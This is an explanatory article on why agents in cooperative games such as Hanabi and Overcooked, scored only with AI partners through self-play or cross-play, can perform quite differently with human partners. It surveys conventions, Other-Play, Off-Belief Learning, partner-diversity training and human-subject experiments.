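# Why agents tested only with AI partners may perform differently with human partners in cooperative games

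## Cooperative games and the ways of scoring an agent

In a fully cooperative game, all players share one score. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use such games to study teamwork, and two common ones are the card game Hanabi and a kitchen game based on the video game Overcooked. Researchers mostly score the programs that play them, called agents, with other AI agents as partners, often copies of themselves. But the builders of many of these agents want them to play with people. If an agent averages 24 points out of 25 in Hanabi with an AI partner, how much can a person conclude from that score about playing with it?

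Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort games by how far the players' interests agree. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises everybody else's. Chess lies at the opposite end, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In between come games with mixed motives: two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Hanabi and Overcooked are games of pure common interest. Nobody can gain by cheating a partner, so when a team does badly the cause is weak play, bad luck or misunderstanding, and not a clash of interests. (That holds for the rules of the game, at least. A bored or annoyed person may care about other things than the score.)

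### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes as a kind of team solitaire. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, so the maximum score is 25. The game is unusual in that players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see their partners' cards but not their own. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

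On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names one colour or rank, identifies every matching card in a partner's hand, and uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. If the card comes next in its colour, it joins the stack; if not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one more turn. A team that loses all three lives scores 0 under the published rules, but Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research counted the cards on the stacks instead. Low averages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

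Players may talk about their cards only through hints, which are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a whole game, using 8 starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and up to 4 from completed stacks. With those hints the team has to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank that its holder cannot see. Good players make up for the shortage by inferring more from a hint than its literal content.

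Bard and colleagues give an example with four players, three of whom are called Anna, Ben and Cara here. The yellow stack has reached 2, while red and blue are still empty. It is Anna's turn, and she can see that Ben holds a red 1, which he could play at once, and a yellow 1, which is now useless. If she points out his 1s, he will not know which to play, so she points out his red card instead. Taken literally, this hint gives Ben very little information, since only three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s. But he can ask why Anna used a token on it, especially when Cara has a playable blue 1 that Anna could have pointed out. The sensible answer is that his red card is playable now, so he plays it. He may even work out that he holds another 1 that is not playable, because otherwise Anna would probably have named the rank.

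Ben's reasoning succeeds only if Anna chose her hint for the reason he supposes. Regular players settle many such interpretations in advance through conventions, which are shared rules that give an action a meaning beyond its literal content. People who play this way score high. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) released 1,858 two-player games from an online community whose members learn a common set of conventions. The games average about 65 turns and 23.37 points, a score that a casual player is unlikely to match. The lowest score was 13. Some shuffles of the deck make 25 impossible however well the team plays.

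### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks work in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while it cooks, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving point. Each soup earns 20 points, which both cooks share, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for instance by picking up an onion or putting it on a counter.

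Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing to hint about. They act at the same moment, though, in a space where they can block each other, and a cook can carry only one thing at a time. The difficulty is partly traffic and partly the division of labour. Carroll and colleagues drew five kitchens that mix the two in different ways:

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to sort out |
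|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight space with a single pot | Keeping out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one with the onions close to the pots, the other with the serving point close to them | Who fills the pots and who serves |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Which way round to walk; clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, provided both cooks choose the same |
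| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, neither of which has everything a soup needs | Passing things across, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | Whether to carry onions all the way round or pass them over the counter, which is quicker |

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses the same five kitchens for its tests. However, game length, ingredients and scoring vary between papers, so an Overcooked score means little unless the rules are given too. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 timesteps. The experiments in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) ran for 1,000 timesteps and gave 1 point per soup. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), the cooks used tomatoes and earned an extra point for each one they put in a pot.

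### Policies, training and the four scores

The state of a game is the complete situation at one moment. In Hanabi, that covers the stacks, the tokens, the lives, every hand and the order of the cards left in the deck. A player observes only part of the state. A policy is the rule a player, human or AI, uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

Programmers have written some Hanabi policies by hand as lists of rules. Most of the stronger recent agents got theirs through reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and the training algorithm adjusts its policy to make choices that led to higher scores more likely. Even for methods meant to learn from little experience, Bard and colleagues proposed a limit of 100 million turns, which is about 1.5 million games at 65 turns each. No human partner could play that many, so agents usually train with copies of themselves.

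Training with a copy and scoring with a copy both go by the name self-play. For the scores, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, give exact definitions. Write $V(p,q)$ for the average final score when a player with policy $p$ teams up with a player with policy $q$. Training involves chance, so an algorithm $\alpha$ produces a somewhat different policy on every run; write $\Pi_\alpha$ for the range of policies it may produce. The self-play score pairs each policy with itself and averages over the runs, which is what the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for:

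$$J_{\text{self}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{p\,\sim\,\Pi_\alpha}\,V(p,p)$$

Cross-play replaces the copy with an AI partner that the agent did not train with. In within-algorithm cross-play the partner comes from a separate run of the same algorithm:

$$J_{\text{within}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{p,\,q\,\sim\,\Pi_\alpha}\,V(p,q)$$

In between-algorithm cross-play, the partner $q$ comes from another algorithm $\beta$, and the score is an average over a pool of such partners. All of these are AI-only scores. In human play, the partner is a person, and the score is an average over whichever people the researchers recruited.

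An agent's scores with different AI partners can be far apart. In tests by Siu and colleagues, an agent trained with off-belief learning averaged 24.17 points in self-play and 23.93 with partners from other runs of the same algorithm, but only 13.54 with agents of other kinds. The last figure depends heavily on which agents are included, and these ranged from strong learned agents to a bot that picks legal moves at random.

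Many researchers aim for zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner the agent has never met or practiced with. Usage varies. Dizdarević and colleagues reserve the term for partners produced by the same algorithm, and use "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may be anyone, including a human. Bard and colleagues would even let an agent first watch ten games played by its future teammates.

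### What each score costs

Once an agent exists, computing its self-play score takes little time. The Hanabi software takes about 0.1 milliseconds per turn, so a 65-turn game takes less than a hundredth of a second plus the time the agents spend choosing moves. Within-algorithm cross-play requires several training runs, which can be slow. One of the agents that Bard and colleagues tested took about seven days to train on a graphics processor. Between-algorithm cross-play requires other people's agents. Siu and colleagues had to leave out two that imitate human players because their makers had not released them. They ran 125 games per pairing of the available agents on a single 28-core machine.

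Siu and colleagues' human experiment involved 241 people, each of whom learned the rules, passed a comprehension check, played four games with each of two agents, and answered questionnaires. A session lasted 30 to 90 minutes and paid up to $30. The researchers set aside the first game with each agent as practice, which left six games per person, or 1,446 in all. That is about 180 games for each of the eight agents, whereas Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 for a self-play average.

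People are also hard to measure, partly because they get tired and improve as they play. In an earlier experiment by the Siu group, with 29 participants, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, whichever agent came first. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any record of finished games. They also noticed that people sitting together pick up cues from eye movements and from how long a partner hesitates.

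That earlier paper, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), also surveys the field as it stood then. Of the 18 Hanabi agents it lists, all have a self-play score, nine have a cross-play score and four have a score with human partners. Siu, Peña and colleagues attribute the shortage of human scores to the time and effort that human experiments demand. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues still called such evaluations costly and hard to reproduce, so they built human proxies, which are models that stand in for a human partner.

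### Score, opinion and contribution

Researchers who test an agent with people have to decide what to measure besides the team's score, because a person may dislike a partner even when the team scores well. In a 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, a hand-coded agent, with Other-Play, a learned agent designed to play with unfamiliar partners. They found no significant difference in score, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and about understanding the partner's intentions.

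Researchers use questionnaires to measure players' opinions. In 2025, Siu and colleagues added up six answers, on topics such as teamwork, trust and predictability, into a single teamwork rating. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) introduced two questionnaire scales for how people perceive a partner. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two AI agents, so the same scales apply to human and AI partners.

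Neither the score nor the questionnaire shows who did the work. In Counter Circuit, one good cook can earn the team a respectable score while the other stands idle. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that a human partner may hide an agent's weakness by compensating for it. Their measure counts how often one cook's action makes the other's next step possible, such as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other takes it to the pot. It excludes exchanges that don't advance the task, such as passing an onion back and forth.

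The researchers tested this with 36 participants and four learned agents. In Forced Coordination, where nobody can finish a soup alone, teams with more useful exchanges tended to earn more points, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. Teams with the agent COLE averaged 76 points and about two useful exchanges in Counter Circuit, compared with 57 points and about eleven exchanges in Forced Coordination. This is good evidence that the score doesn't always reflect how a team works, but weaker evidence about idleness, because two hard-working cooks who each make their own soups from start to finish would also have no exchanges. Identifying an idle partner requires counting the tasks each player completes, as some earlier researchers have done.

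Siu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to doubt that training agents on records of human games would close the gap between AI-only scores and human play. Such agents likely miss how people change their effort or strategy when they lose trust in a partner during play, meaning they stop expecting the partner to help reach the shared goal. Games played only by humans also likely leave significant parts of the state space (the set of all possible situations) unvisited, because every player starts with some basic level of reasoning. Siu and colleagues offer both reasons in an appendix and test neither.

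## Theory of why AI-only scores need not carry over to people

Even if people never lost trust in a partner and never led a game into situations the agent had not encountered in training, the agent's AI-only score would not be enough to tell how well it plays with people, because its AI-only score and its score with people are averages over different partners.

Most papers on this subject write $J(a,b)$ for $V(a,b)$, the average score of a team with policies $a$ and $b$. Self-play training looks for a policy that makes $J(a,a)$ as large as possible. Human play is

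$$J_{\text{human}}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim H}\,J(a,h)$$

where $H$ stands for the policies people bring to the game, weighted by how common they are. Picture a table with a row for each agent and a column for each partner. The self-play score is the single cell where an agent meets itself, while human play is a weighted average over the cells for human partners in the same row. The first puts almost no limit on the second. If a share $w$ of people play exactly like the agent, and scores cannot be negative, human play is at least $w\,J(a,a)$. For an agent with habits that no person has, $w$ is zero and so is the guarantee.

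Bard and colleagues explain why self-play has a much better record in chess, Go and poker. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing policy alone. A two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss may have several equilibria, but each player can follow a different one and lose nothing. A policy from any of them therefore has a worst-case guarantee against every opponent, including people. Cooperative games have no such guarantee. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that have to swerve to avoid a collision. They avoid it if both choose left or both choose right, but robots from separate self-play runs would crash half the time.

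Cross-play instead averages an agent's score over a pool of AI partners. This average is informative about people if the pool contains policies that respond as people do, in roughly the right proportions. More exactly, if every person could be matched with a pool member so that the agent's scores with the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the matching respected how common each kind of person is, then the agent's average scores in cross-play and human play would also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. But nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a real game without testing people.

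Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defend within-algorithm cross-play more modestly, as an easily measured proxy for coordination with new partners. If separate runs of one method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with anybody else. Cross-play is therefore a sensible filter for methods, though it can reject a good policy. For example, a method that teaches half its cars to keep left and half to keep right has poor cross-play, but the cars that keep left would do fine in Britain.

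### The lever game

Hu and colleagues' paper includes a simple game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the team scores only if both players choose the same lever.

In self-play, the agent learns to choose one of the nine 1-point levers, and its copy chooses the same one, so they score 1. Which of the nine it learns is random, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. An algorithm that always chose the 0.9-point lever would score 0.9 in both pairings.

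Now suppose that 70% of people (an invented figure) choose the odd lever because it stands out, and the other 30% spread evenly over the rest. An agent that chooses the odd lever averages $0.7\times0.9=0.63$ with people. An agent that chooses any other lever matches its partner 3.3% of the time and averages 0.03.

| Lever the agent chooses | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | Human play |
|---|---|---|---|
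| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| The odd one that pays 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The policy that does better in self-play scores only about a twentieth as much as the other policy when paired with people. This reversal doesn't depend much on the 70% figure. If the remaining people spread their choices evenly over the other levers, the odd lever is the better choice whenever more than 11% of people choose it.

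Part of the loss has nothing to do with the agent, because people don't all agree with one another. Let $b^*$ be the policy that does best with people on average. Then

$$J(a,a)-J_{\text{human}}(a)=\big[J(a,a)-J_{\text{human}}(b^*)\big]+\big[J_{\text{human}}(b^*)-J_{\text{human}}(a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the part of the gap that would remain even with the best possible partner in this agent's place, and the second is the additional loss from using this agent instead. For a 1-point lever, the gap is 0.97 points, of which 0.37 would remain with any partner and 0.60 comes from the agent's choice. Neither bracket can be calculated from AI-only scores.

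How often each type of partner appears in a pool matters, as well as which types it includes. A pool of ten bots, one for each lever, covers every choice a person could make. But an agent that picks a 1-point lever scores 0.10 with this pool, and one that picks the odd lever scores 0.09, so cross-play still wrongly ranks the 1-point lever higher.

### Conventions

In Hanabi, conventions play the same role as the levers. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) distinguish conventions from grounded information, which is true whatever the partner intended. When a partner points out a green card, its colour is grounded information, and any agreed extra meaning, such as "play this", is a convention. Conventions can also build on one another. Once a hint means "play this", a player can signal that something else is more urgent by not playing the card.

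Experienced people combine conventions in this way. Bard and colleagues describe a move called the finesse, which can be shown with Anna, Ben and Cara from the earlier example. Anna points out Cara's red 2, although nobody has played the red 1. Cara will probably think she can play the 2, which would lose the team a life. Ben moves before Cara and can see that she is about to make this mistake. The only sensible reason for Anna's hint is that Ben holds the red 1 in a predictable place, such as his newest card, so he plays that card and Cara's 2 becomes playable. Anna has used one hint token to get two cards played. If Ben takes hints only at face value, he doesn't know to play the red 1, and Anna's hint loses the team a life.

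Self-play agents also develop conventions, but these arise by chance during training. Hu and colleagues (2020) examined agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method. One agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

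### Other-Play

Other-Play changes self-play so that such accidental conventions fail during training and the agent doesn't learn them. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the designer can swap the nine 1-point levers with each other, but not with the remaining lever, which has a different payoff. In Hanabi, the designer can swap the five colours.

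At the start of every training game, the algorithm draws a random relabelling for each copy of the agent separately. What one copy sees as red, the other may see as blue. Training then proceeds as usual, which amounts to looking for the policy that solves

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(a,\phi(a))$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(a)$ is the same policy with its labels shuffled. Consider the policy "choose lever 3". Its partner's lever 3 could now be any of the nine, so the policy earns only 0.11. The policy "choose the odd lever" earns 0.9 under every shuffle, so training ends up there.

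In Hanabi, shuffling the colours likewise breaks a rule such as "a red hint means play your fifth card". But the rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" still works after any shuffle, and Hu and colleagues (2020) found that an Other-Play agent using this rule was the worst partner in its group.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that the problem can arise even without bad luck in training. In their two-stage lever game, two players choose between two levers twice. They gain a point for matching and lose one for differing, and each sees the other's first choice before making the second. Without labels on the levers, the players have an even chance of matching in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan earns an average of 0.5. Other-Play rates the two plans equally, so one training run may learn to repeat and another to switch.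 When paired, those two agents average −0.5, because whenever they match in the first round, they differ in the second. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play for the basic version of Other-Play in Hanabi. They fix the algorithm with a tie-breaking rule, but both partners have to agree on the rule in advance, and their version of it is a randomly initialised neural network, which a human partner would not have.

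Other-Play also assumes that the partner uses no shared labels and has prepared for strangers in the same way, but people do share labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York without an agreed meeting place may both think of the same landmark. If the ten levers stood in a row and, hypothetically, 60% of people chose the leftmost, which pays 1, and 20% chose the odd one, then choosing the leftmost would earn 0.60 on average. Choosing the odd one, as Other-Play does, would earn only 0.18. Even so, in a small test Other-Play scored higher with people than a self-play agent did, though well below its own AI-only scores.

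### Off-Belief Learning

What a hint reveals about hidden cards depends on the policy of whoever gave it. In self-play that policy is the agent's own, so signals and their readings grow together into a private code. Off-Belief Learning prevents this by separating the past from the future. The agent treats all past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while training assumes that all future actions will come from $\pi_1$, the policy it is producing. In symbols, for a player who has seen the history $\tau^i$,

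$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big]$$

Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ is the player's belief about the full situation $\tau$, hidden cards included, on the assumption that everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the score to expect if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from then on. In Hanabi, the training works roughly like this:

1. A belief model learns from games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen.
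2. At each turn of a training game, the algorithm draws an imaginary hand for the player from this model.
3. It tries the agent's action in the imaginary game and lets the partner reply using the current $\pi_1$.
4. It adjusts the agent towards the score it can expect from there, and not towards what happened in the real game.

At the first level, $\pi_0$ picks actions at random, so a hint of "green" tells the partner almost nothing beyond which cards are green. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) notes one exception, which is that a hint has to match at least one card, so the hand affects which hints are legal. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because the partner will act on the facts in them later. The second level uses the first-level policy as its $\pi_0$. A first-level player tends to point out useful cards, so a second-level player can infer that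 a card someone has pointed out is more likely to be useful. Each further level adds another step of inference.

Hu and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must say which it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents learned a code for the light, but the code was reversed in half the runs, so agents from different runs scored either 10 or −10 when paired. First-level agents gave up the 5 points and scored 5 with every partner.

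In two-player Hanabi, the same paper reports these averages. Clone Bot is an AI trained by behaviour cloning on human games.

| Agent | With a copy | With separate runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

SAD, Other-Play and level 4 score within 0.2 points of each other in self-play, but up to 16 points apart with Clone Bot. The SAD agents used different networks, so their row is not strictly comparable, but self-play scores would still be a poor guide to scores with Clone Bot. The scores for separate runs are a somewhat better guide, although Other-Play scores higher than level 1 there and 5 points lower with Clone Bot. Clone Bot is itself an AI partner, so its column does not directly measure play with people.

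Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, there is only one possible $\pi_1$, so in principle every run arrives at the same policy. The proof requires players to take turns. In a game with a single simultaneous move, such as the lever game, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and the method reduces to self-play. Putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player doesn't help much here. The second player, assuming a random first move, prefers the nine 1-point levers equally, and the first player then does the same. With little randomness in the choices, the resulting policy is unique but scores about 0.11 even with its own copy.

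When the partner is a person, the method assumes that they chose their past actions as the level below would have, which is false if they used the finesse. People may also reason to a different depth, usually a few steps, and fewer when they expect an inexperienced partner. Hu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that people discard in ways meant to be predictable and adapt to each other within a game. An Off-Belief agent updates its beliefs about the cards throughout the game, but its assumption about its partner stays the same.

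### Four sources of the gap

Besides mismatched conventions, an agent may lose points with a human partner because the person leads it into states it never trained on. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which this happens without any clash of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob could read every bulb correctly without knowing Alice's habits. But self-play agents got used to the few bulbs their own partner lit and failed with unfamiliar partners, whereas a Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random played perfectly with everyone.

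They then measured the effect in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play that began each game from one of a varied set of states. They collected these states by pairing the agents during training, but each agent trained only with copies of itself, so different agents had no chance to agree on conventions. The table gives the gap, in points, between self-play and within-algorithm cross-play scores.

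| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the gap. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, 60% of the gap remains, although cross-play itself doubled from 96 to 198 points. That kitchen is also the one where cooks must agree on a direction, so some of the remainder may well come from conventions. And the extra states came from AI pairs, so they need not include the ones people create. When Gessler and colleagues tried some older agents themselves, putting plates on several counters was enough to upset them even in Cramped Room. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the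 same onion. (An error in an unfamiliar state can also lead to even less familiar ones.)

Differences in human skill and speed are a third source. They can lower the score even when both players agree on the plan and the agent has seen every state. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter saves time only if the other cook picks them up promptly. With a slow partner, the agent may do better to carry them itself. A self-play partner is as fast and skilled as the agent, so the agent never trains with a slower one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, try to add this variety by including copies saved early and midway through training in their pool of partners. But these half-trained agents may be weak in different ways from human beginners. Bard and colleagues observe that people signal playable cards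 and act on partial hints in their first game of Hanabi, because they think about what the other player intends.

Finally, people change as they play. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people and AI systems in a card game that depends on timing, where a player makes an error by playing too early. People were the only group whose success rate rose consistently over the game with all five types of partner. People may also begin differently depending on whom they believe they are playing with. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move (40%). With an AI partner and the same rules for communication, nobody appeared to use that strategy, and the most common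 one was to always cooperate (40%, against 15% with a human). That game has mixed motives, so the figures don't transfer to Hanabi. But if something similar happens in Hanabi, the population $H$ depends on the agent, and one should write $H_a$.

A fixed AI partner, which applies the same rule in every round whatever the agent did earlier, cannot reveal this fourth source. For example, suppose two agents each play ten rounds of a lever game in which both levers are worth 1 point. The steady agent chooses lever 1 five times and then lever 2 five times, while the restless agent alternates between them.

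| Partner | Steady agent | Restless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always lever 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Always lever 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Always some other lever | 0 | 0 |
| A person who starts on lever 1, then copies the agent's last choice | 9 | 1 |

With a fixed partner, the score depends only on how often the agent chooses each lever, and the two agents choose each one equally often. The same holds for a partner who chooses at random with unchanging odds, and for an average over any pool of such partners. Testing with fixed partners therefore cannot distinguish these agents, however large the pool, even though one of them is nine times better with this person.

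Many learned agents do remember what has happened in a game and respond to it. They could reveal the difference, but only if they respond to it as people do. An AI partner, for instance, seems unlikely to lose trust after an odd-looking move. Siu and colleagues suspect that people may, even when the move was good and its purpose becomes clear only later.

### Would a diverse enough pool close the gap?

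Many researchers think agents should be trained and tested with a more diverse pool of AI partners, and some results support this. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with a varied pool in many generated kitchens. In two kitchens that were not in its training, 73 people scored higher with it than with five rival agents. The partners in the pool also differed in their habits. In the same situation in Counter Circuit, some went to the pot and others walked away to the left.

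In principle, training with a sufficiently diverse pool of AI partners would also prepare an agent for people, but this depends on what "sufficiently diverse" means. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines it in terms of best responses. A best response to a partner is a policy that scores as high as possible with that partner. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and a minimum coverage set is one that would no longer cover every partner if any policy were removed. The ideal training pool then includes, for each policy in the minimum coverage set, at least one partner to which that policy is a best response.

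In the lever game, the minimum coverage set has ten members, one for each lever, so the pool needs at least ten partners. Self-play runs will supply only the nine that choose 1-point levers. Adding more runs will not produce the tenth, because self-play training favors the higher score and the tenth lever is worth only 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to work well with a population of self-play agents will therefore choose among the 1-point levers and never the 0.9-point one. With the imaginary people from before, it would score 0.03, even after training with every convention that self-play can produce. More generally, Rahman and colleagues note that using different random seeds does not guarantee enough diversity. Rewarding partners for being incompatible with one another is an alternative, but it can produce partners that sabotage the game with anyone but their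 intended teammate.

For a game like Hanabi, nobody could list the whole set. Suppose each of the ten possible hints always meant "play" or "discard" for a particular one of five cards. That already allows $10^{10}$ codes, most of them terrible, and real conventions also depend on the stacks, the discards and who moves next. Rahman and colleagues call the full enumeration intractable and use a limited number of policies to approximate the set.

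Even if an agent has trained with every kind of partner and knows a good reply to each, it still has to work out which partner it has, and a one-shot game leaves no time for that. With ten lever-pulling bots in equal numbers, the best average score it can get is 0.10. To do better, it needs either a longer game, in which it can learn about its partner, or a training pool in which each strategy is as common as it is among people. The pool would also have to include partners who are slow in the way people are, and partners who adapt to the agent as people do. Hardly any of this can be worked out from the rules of the game. To decide how common each strategy should be and how partners should adapt, the designer would need to have watched people play, preferably with agents like the one being tested.

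## Experiments that score the same agents with AI and human partners

In their 2019 paper on Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play or in a population of other learning agents. They trained another agent with a behaviour clone as its partner, which is a model that predicts from recorded games what a person would do next. The first group scored very well with copies of themselves, but with a human proxy they did much worse than the agent trained with the clone. They then repeated the comparison with real people and found the same pattern, though less strongly.

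Part of the reason may be that people make up for a weak partner. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that this narrows the gap between agents. If a person working alone can serve two soups in a game, worth 40 points in total, an agent that stands in a corner would score 40 with that person but nothing with a copy of itself. A beginner may also lower a fast agent's score. Both effects bring the scores of good and bad agents closer together, so if two agents still score very differently with people, their real contributions probably differ even more.

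### Hanabi scores with people

In Hanabi it is harder to make up for a bad partner, because nobody can see their own cards. Siu and colleagues collected the published two-player scores in their 2021 paper. These are the four agents that had a score with people:

| Agent | Type | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
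| Implicature | Hand-written rules | 18.9 | none | about 15 |
| Intentional | Hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

SAD+AUX is the SAD agent with an extra training task. It matches Other-Play in self-play and scores 1.4 points lower in cross-play, where plain SAD scored only 3.0. Judging by these AI-only scores, the extra task seems to fix SAD's poor cross-play almost completely. But with human partners, SAD+AUX scores 6.6 points lower than Other-Play.

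Both of those human scores come from the test by Hu and colleagues (2020), in which the same people played one game with each agent, so the gap cannot be due to one agent getting better players. Cross-play ranked the two agents correctly, but the gap between them was almost five times as large with human partners. Neither cross-play score showed how far the agent's score would fall with people, which was 6.7 points for Other-Play and 11.9 for SAD+AUX.

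The Intentional agent, by contrast, scored higher with people than with a copy of itself. Its rules, like those of the Implicature agent, draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims. Roughly, a cooperative speaker says what is informative and relevant, so a listener can work out why they said it. People already reason this way in their first game of Hanabi, which may be why they played well with the agent. The agent may also be a weak player, in which case replacing one of its two copies in self-play with a competent person should raise the score whatever its rules are. The scores don't show which explanation mattered more.

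Siu and colleagues warn that earlier researchers had no standard test conditions. The number of deals, the partners used for cross-play, the human players and the scoring of lost games all varied. Hundreds of people took part in the experiments with the two rule-based agents, but far fewer took part in the one with the learned agents, which also did not account for the players' experience. The difference between 15.0 for Intentional and 15.8 for Other-Play is therefore not meaningful. The difference between 15.0 and 9.2 is harder to dismiss, although better players or more lenient scoring could account for some of it.

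Siu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison between Other-Play and the hand-coded SmartBot, because the same 29 people played with both agents and did not know which was which. SmartBot had a slightly lower self-play score (23.0), and nobody had published a score for it with any other partner. The researchers expected Other-Play to win, but the agents' scores with people did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$). The test was small, with 87 games for each agent, so it could have missed a difference of a point or two. Players who called themselves experienced scored higher with SmartBot, with a correlation of 0.25. For Other-Play, the correlation was 0.19 and not significant. The two correlations are so close that they are weak evidence that experience helps with only one of the agents.

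### Fictitious Co-Play and COLE

By 2021 Overcooked researchers had begun to train agents with a crowd of AI partners instead of a single copy. Strouse and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It works like this:

1. Train several agents by ordinary self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they pick up different habits.
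2. Save each agent early in training, partway through and at the end, so that the collection includes weak players as well as strong ones.
3. Freeze all the saved agents and train a new agent with them as partners.

The FCP agent cannot rely on any one partner's conventions, and it has to cope with partners who are slow or make mistakes. In tests by Strouse and colleagues, it scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population or with a behaviour clone. It ranked first both with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. FCP also uses no human data, which helps when such data is scarce.

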